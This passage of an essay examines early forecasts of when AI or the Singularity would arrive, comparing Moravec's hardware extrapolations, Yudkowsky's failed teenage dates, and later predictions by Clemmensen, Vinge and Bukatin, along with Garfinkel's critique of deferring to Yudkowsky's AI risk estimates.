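- how much computing power it takes to build an AI at each level of knowledge.

The first has followed a steady curve, so a forecaster can extend it. The second is much harder to measure, and he wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the third. A forecaster who doesn't know all three can't make a reliable forecast.

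Let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what people know about building minds, and R(K) the computing power they need with that knowledge. AI becomes possible in the first year when C(t) is at least R(K(t)). Moravec in effect fixed R at 10¹³. Yudkowsky thought that R starts at an unknown level and falls as knowledge grows, so the date depends on when rising C meets falling R, and forecasters can project only C.

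The table uses invented requirements to show how much this matters. It gives the year in which AI becomes possible under each one, assuming the best computers perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at the start of 2010 and double in speed every eighteen months.

| Operations per second needed with the knowledge of 2010 | Requirement halves every 2 years | Requirement halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
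| 10¹⁸ | 2018 | 2021 |
| 10²² | 2029 | 2036 |
| 10²⁶ | 2041 | 2052 |

All six dates use the same hardware curve, so Moravec could not have learned which of them to believe by studying the growth of computing power, however carefully.

Yudkowsky had his imaginary Moravec reply, reasonably, that evolution produced human intelligence blindly, so engineers, who can think ahead, should not need vastly more computing power than evolution used. Yudkowsky answered that, by the same argument, computers should match the vision and agility of spiders long before they matched people, and that computers had done badly at this.

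Yudkowsky also compared computing power with electrical power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He thought they would use computation just as differently. This comparison goes a little too far, since thinking is much closer to computation than to electricity. Somebody who knew in 1988 that the best computers had a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power had some reason to doubt that AI was imminent. Yudkowsky had Humbali, a rather obtuse character, make a version of this point, and replied that such a wide range of dates might contain the right one by coincidence. That reply is correct for anyone who wants a particular year.

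The dialogue ends with a 2020 report commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which gave a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky called the report's method useless for timing AI and also thought the date was too late. His imaginary opponents object that these claims conflict, and he concedes "some justice to that". But the two views are compatible, because a person can expect researchers to find more efficient ways to build AI than the report assumed without knowing when.

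### Yudkowsky's own dates by the same standard

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Singularity Institute's successor, read a draft of the dialogue and thought Yudkowsky should acknowledge the predictions he had made as a teenager. Yudkowsky added a scene set in 1999, in which he quotes his estimates from that year that a seed AI would arrive in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. Elsewhere he admits that predicting AI from biology "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it". He also recalls getting a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science-fiction convention.

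His calculation of 2021 fails by the dialogue's standard for the same reason as Moravec's. It extended the curve for computing power, took the brain's power as the amount required, and left out knowledge. His first argument for 2008 extrapolated other people's forecasts and used none of these three factors.

His January 2001 reasons look better because they addressed all three. He assumed that computing power would keep growing, he had lowered his estimate of how much was needed, and he thought he knew how to design the AI. But only his own judgement supported the last two. In the dialogue, he allows that somebody might know an important technical secret before the rest of the world does, but he would expect that person to also make bold predictions about the near future, and presumably to get them right.

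In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute made a bold claim of this kind about Flare, a programming language it was developing for writing a seed AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel's 2022 essay, quotes the documentation, which promised solutions to problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Garfinkel had not evaluated Flare in detail, but he found little sign that Yudkowsky's technical work from those years had been useful for later AI. If Garfinkel is right, Yudkowsky failed the test he later proposed, and readers in 2001 had little reason to trust his more distant date.

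Yudkowsky judged himself more gently. He wrote that his nineteen-year-old self was "not completely foolish" about timelines, because for all anyone knew in 1999, six years of very hard work might have been enough. He thought Moravec's hardware estimate was almost irrelevant, so the correct answer was "I don't know." This is a fair defence of aiming for 2005, but not of his October 2001 estimate that the Singularity had a 90% chance of falling between 2005 and 2020, since someone who doesn't know can't be that sure.

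He also excused his younger self, half in jest, for not putting probability distributions on his forecasts, saying that almost nobody did so in 1999. But he was already giving probabilities in the plan he announced on January 1, 2000, which put percentages on when nanotechnology would arrive. His ranges were too narrow.

Yudkowsky preferred being "plainly and simply wrong" to hiding a bad guess inside a dignified wide range. This has some merit, because someone who predicts 2008 learns by 2009 whether they were right. But other people were making decisions based on his dates. Fehlinger asked him about his mortgage, and donors were paying for the project. A wide range would have served them better, even if it were centered on the same mistaken guess.

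In 2021 Yudkowsky still used his old argument from the slowness of neurons, but he no longer calculated a date from it. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", though he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. He also said that he moved his timelines a little later than his first impression, because time seemed to run slower than he guessed. One would expect this kind of small correction from someone who had learned from his early dates.

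### Clemmensen and Vinge

In January 2002, in the message where he described the breakthrough that might produce a superintelligence without warning, Clemmensen said he still believed he was correct. He ended by saying that 2006 was "a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous". That is a much weaker claim, because it could describe a date with a 5% chance of being right, whereas someone who believes a date is correct should give it better than even odds.

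He doesn't seem to have published a verdict after his deadline, 1 May 2006, passed. The limit of "at most 20 years" that he gave Samantha Atkins in October 2001 has passed too. When he called the date arbitrary, he conceded only that he had no particular reason for choosing ten years. He never withdrew his account of how the Singularity would happen, and the missed date doesn't refute it, because nothing in that account required ten years.

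In the notes for his July 2010 talk, Vinge wrote that friends were asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. He answered that he still thought it the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe, and still expected it between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge thought hardware was progressing as Moravec had predicted in a later book. His main evidence of progress in AI itself was that computer models and Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as data comes in, had come to dominate the sciences. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be especially informative. He was most impressed by the number of routes to superintelligence. Besides AI and intelligence amplification, he listed networks of people and computers, and "Digital Gaia", a world filled with tiny connected sensors and processors. He thought hundreds of thousands of researchers were working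 on these routes, many without knowing it, and he compared the result to an avalanche.

This is a good argument that the Singularity doesn't depend on any single project, but it gives little support for 2030 because Vinge didn't say how far any of the routes still had to go. Hardware was the only part he could compare with a schedule, and it had also kept to the schedule Moravec used to predict strong AI by 2010.

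However, the passing of five and a half years gave him little reason to change his mind. Suppose that in 1993 he had given a 5% chance to dates before 2005, another 5% to dates after 2030, and spread the rest evenly over the years between. By July 2010, with no Singularity so far, the chance that it would come after 2030 or never would have risen only to about 7%. By October 2026 it would be about 25%, ignoring everything learned about AI in the meantime.

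In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky said he suspected that Vinge's headline figure of thirty years was a self-deprecating joke alluding to Charles Platt's complaint about such forecasts. He treated the window of 2005 to 2030 as Vinge's real prediction and said it was too early to judge. In his 2010 talk, Vinge described the Singularity as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By October 2026 nobody had built one, and Vinge's window had a little over four years left.

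### Bukatin's running commentary

Michael Bukatin keeps a page of links on futurism at Brandeis University's computer science department. In *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, he recalled that in about 1998 he had made a "gut-feeling estimate" that the technology needed for the Singularity would probably exist by some point between late 2010 and late 2014. Writing on 25 December 2010, as that period was beginning, he decided to stick to the estimate. His record continues well past 2014.

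He had noticed that people tended to push their predicted dates later as time went on. Clemmensen had reported the opposite in 2002. Both relied on impressions, and both may have been right about the forecasts they had seen.

Bukatin defended his estimate by pointing to changes in how people wrote software. Small teams could now build programs quickly in languages such as Python and join components written in different languages. Free tools let non-specialists use machine learning. He thought programmers could use these advances together to make software that writes software, and that existing computers were powerful enough to run a general AI.

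In May 2020 he added a remark that began by admitting the Singularity had obviously not happened. He pointed instead to the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, which he dated for convenience to the publication of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in December 2012. He said that there had still not been enough progress in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) or metalearning (learning how to learn), and that nobody had an artificial software engineer or researcher.

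Bukatin's short remark is more useful than a general admission of error because he names the parts that were late. It also shows where his 2010 argument went wrong. He was right to focus on machine learning and automatic programming, which did become central, but he thought the existing tools were nearly sufficient.

In December 2022 he added that a second revolution had begun a few weeks after his previous remark, with the language model GPT-3. Computers could now write reasonably decent programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and he thought the Singularity might be "really, really close now". He had also written in 2010 that general AI was almost within reach. His evidence was much better in 2022, because computers now had the ability he had only hoped for in 2010. But they might still have lacked other necessary abilities, and he had already overlooked that possibility once.

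### Do the early dates count against Yudkowsky's later warnings?

By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly arguing that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human welfare, was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel wrote his essay after one such warning had frightened many readers. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimate more than to that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

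Garfinkel used the early forecasts as part of his evidence. He thought the nanotechnology prediction was especially relevant because Yudkowsky had been unusually confident that a new technology would soon bring disaster, as he later was about AI. The essay also covers later claims, including Yudkowsky's expectation in a 2008 debate with Hanson that a small team with little computing power might suddenly produce a world-changing AI.

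Yudkowsky seems to have been overconfident around 2000. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and in October 2001 he gave the Singularity a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2020. If both probabilities had been sound and the forecasts independent, he would have had a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong about both. Even if the forecasts were closely linked, the chance would have been at most 1 in 20. However, Garfinkel chose his examples because they were bad, and anyone who makes enough forecasts will get some badly wrong.

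Some of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the early writings to a foolish high-school essay, of the kind anyone might have written and most people have since lost. In his reflections after the discussion, Garfinkel replied that very few young people decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky was twenty when he announced his plan and twenty-two when he gave the 90% range. In the 2021 dialogue, he says he would like to call himself a reckless teenager, but that by 1999 people were inviting him to online discussions of the Singularity and mentioning him in books, so he was being wrong as "a minor public intellectual".

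Yudkowsky's age also matters because a forecast he made at twenty is weaker evidence about his judgement at forty than one made at thirty-five would be, particularly if he has changed his methods since. Garfinkel doubted that he had. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failed predictions into account, and the mistakes he did write about concerned the safety of AI. This account is right about the 2008 essay but omits the 2006 message, in which Yudkowsky threw out his earlier futurism, and the 2021 dialogue, in which he quoted two of the failed forecasts and said he now adjusted his timelines. These admissions are brief, though, and in the dialogue he jokingly asks the reader to ignore one of them.

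Another commenter thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had seen that AI would be dangerous long before most people took the idea seriously, and the commenter wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for a pioneer. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. Someone may be the first to take up an idea because the evidence is good, or because he is more willing than others to believe things without much evidence.

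They also disagreed about how much the exact probability matters. The commenter argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would rarely change which project a donor should fund. Another participant replied that his overconfidence would matter a great deal to a donor considering work to prevent engineered pandemics. That work makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%. A donor who took the 99.99% figure from Yudkowsky would therefore give almost nothing to pandemic prevention.

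Other critics reject the whole outlook behind the forecasts. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* describes Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Becker considers it implausible and morally fraught to think that superintelligent AI will free people from biology and let them build a society that keeps growing in space. A favourable review, *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, calls the beliefs of some of the rich and influential men in the book "frankly unhinged". The reviewer had encountered similar optimism in 2005 as a guest speaker on nanotechnology at a Foresight weekend in San Francisco. The failed dates show only that the technology didn't come when Yudkowsky expected it, which doesn't prove Becker's broader case.

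For the same reason, the failed dates do not refute Yudkowsky's warning about AI. A geologist who wrongly predicts an eruption for 2010 has not shown that the volcano is extinct, but people should trust the geologist's next date less and look at the measurements themselves. Garfinkel recommends roughly this when he urges readers to study Yudkowsky's arguments without deferring to his conclusions.

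Until 2002, Yudkowsky was so sure a superintelligence would turn out well that he wanted to build one as fast as possible, so the early record also doesn't show that he was always inclined to predict disaster from AI. He was too pessimistic about nanotechnology and, by his own later account, far too optimistic about AI. In both cases he was too sure of an argument he could not yet test. A reader who wants to correct for this should consider disaster less certain than he does, but has no reason to rule it out.
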